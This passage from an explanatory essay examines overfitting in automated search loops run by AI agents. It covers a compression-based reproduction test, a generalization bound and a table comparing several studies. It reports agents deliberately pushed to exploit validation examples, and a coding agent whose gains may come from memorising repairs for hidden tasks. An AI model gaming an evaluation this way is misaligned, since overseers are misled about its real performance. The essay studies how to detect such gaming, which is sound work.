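If the hypothesis is right, gains from memorising the validation set should disappear in reproduction, because the memorised details won't fit in the prompt. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the agents they had pushed to exploit the validation examples. Those agents had overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and reproducers with 128-token prompts fell short of the explorer at all 38. The reproducers also fell short at 6 of the 64 checkpoints without overfitting, so those 6 were false alarms.

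The coding agent's developers could try the same test. They would describe the latest change in a few words, such as "add a tool that shows files by line range", and have a fresh copy of the incumbent implement it without feedback from the acceptance set. If the original candidate's gain came from storing repairs for hidden tasks, the reimplemented version would not show it.

The published threshold, which allows a score 5% lower in relative terms, would be far too loose for this purpose. The candidate with the file-viewing tool solved 72.4% of the tasks, so a copy would pass with 68.8%. The incumbent scored 70%, so a copy that left it unchanged would still pass. A stricter threshold would need many more than 500 tasks to distinguish a lost gain from noise. The published threshold is also too loose for CIFAR-10, where a reproducer with 89.3% accuracy would count as matching an explorer with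 94%.

The experiment therefore shows that compression can expose blatant overfitting, but not that it would detect a bias of two or three points, which is the more likely problem in an ordinary loop. The error rates also wouldn't carry over directly. If only 5% of checkpoints were overfitted, instead of 37%, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about a third of the flags would be correct.

A successful reproduction doesn't certify the explorer's own model either. The mathematical guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, because that model alone depends on the validation set through nothing but the prompt. For prompts of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, and *n* validation examples, the bound on its error is

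√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/*δ*))/(2*n*)).

With a 32-token limit, a vocabulary of 100,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 19.6 points for 5,000 examples and 6.2 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues explain that the formula is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. A bound that gave more weight to plausible prompts would be tighter, but constructing one for agent-written prompts remains an open problem.

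Contamination from pretraining could also defeat the test, because a reproducer that remembers the validation examples could repeat an inflated score.

### Which conditions explain the differences?

| Search | Length | Examples that guided it | Feedback | Result on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 34 methods | 6 models | Exact error, plus the models' results | No improvement |
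| Duston and colleagues, GPT 5.4 | 400 iterations | Validation split | Exact scores and diagnoses | Worse than the starting formula |
| Duston and colleagues, Seed 2.0 | 400 iterations | Validation split | Exact scores and diagnoses | 62% and 83% of the gain carried over |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 72 hours on eight processors | A tenth of each competition's labelled data | Scores | Still improving at the end |
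| Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | Up to several hundred iterations | 5,000 to 50,000 on seven of eight tasks | Exact scores | Close to the validation scores |
| Borthwick | About 10 to 14 new agents per run | 66 or 100 | Full results for each example | Ahead of competitors, gap unclear |

The length of a search doesn't by itself explain how much it overfits. The search with 34 methods overfitted completely, while some with hundreds of iterations hardly overfitted. But length can matter within one search, as the extension from 400 to 800 iterations shows.

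The number of independent examples probably matters a great deal, since the worst case had six and the runs by Bertran and colleagues had thousands. This is an inference from comparing different studies, because no study in the table varied only the size of the holdout. RoboPhD's success with 66 examples shows that a small set doesn't rule out real progress, at least in a short search.

The evidence on search style is more direct. When Duston and colleagues removed the mechanisms that kept proposals varied, overfitting got worse within the same system and on the same data. Making small additions to a single champion seems riskier than choosing among quite different designs. The evidence on feedback is weaker because the one-bit experiment had hardly any overfitting to prevent, and the agents that could read the validation examples also had different instructions.

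The amount of overfitting may also depend on how much real improvement is still available. ωB97M-V was already the product of decades of human work, so few proposals could truly beat it, and a large share of the apparent gains would be luck. The research agents began with simple starter code, where good changes are common and have large effects. No study in the table tests this directly, but ZayxShawn's prompt experiments fit the idea, since a much larger share of greedily accepted edits was false when no large improvement was available.

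If this is right, a loop's early record is a poor guide to its later reliability. A coding agent that solves 70% of its tasks may make real improvements for many rounds, then begin to overfit as the obvious improvements run out, even though the tasks, grader and acceptance rule haven't changed.
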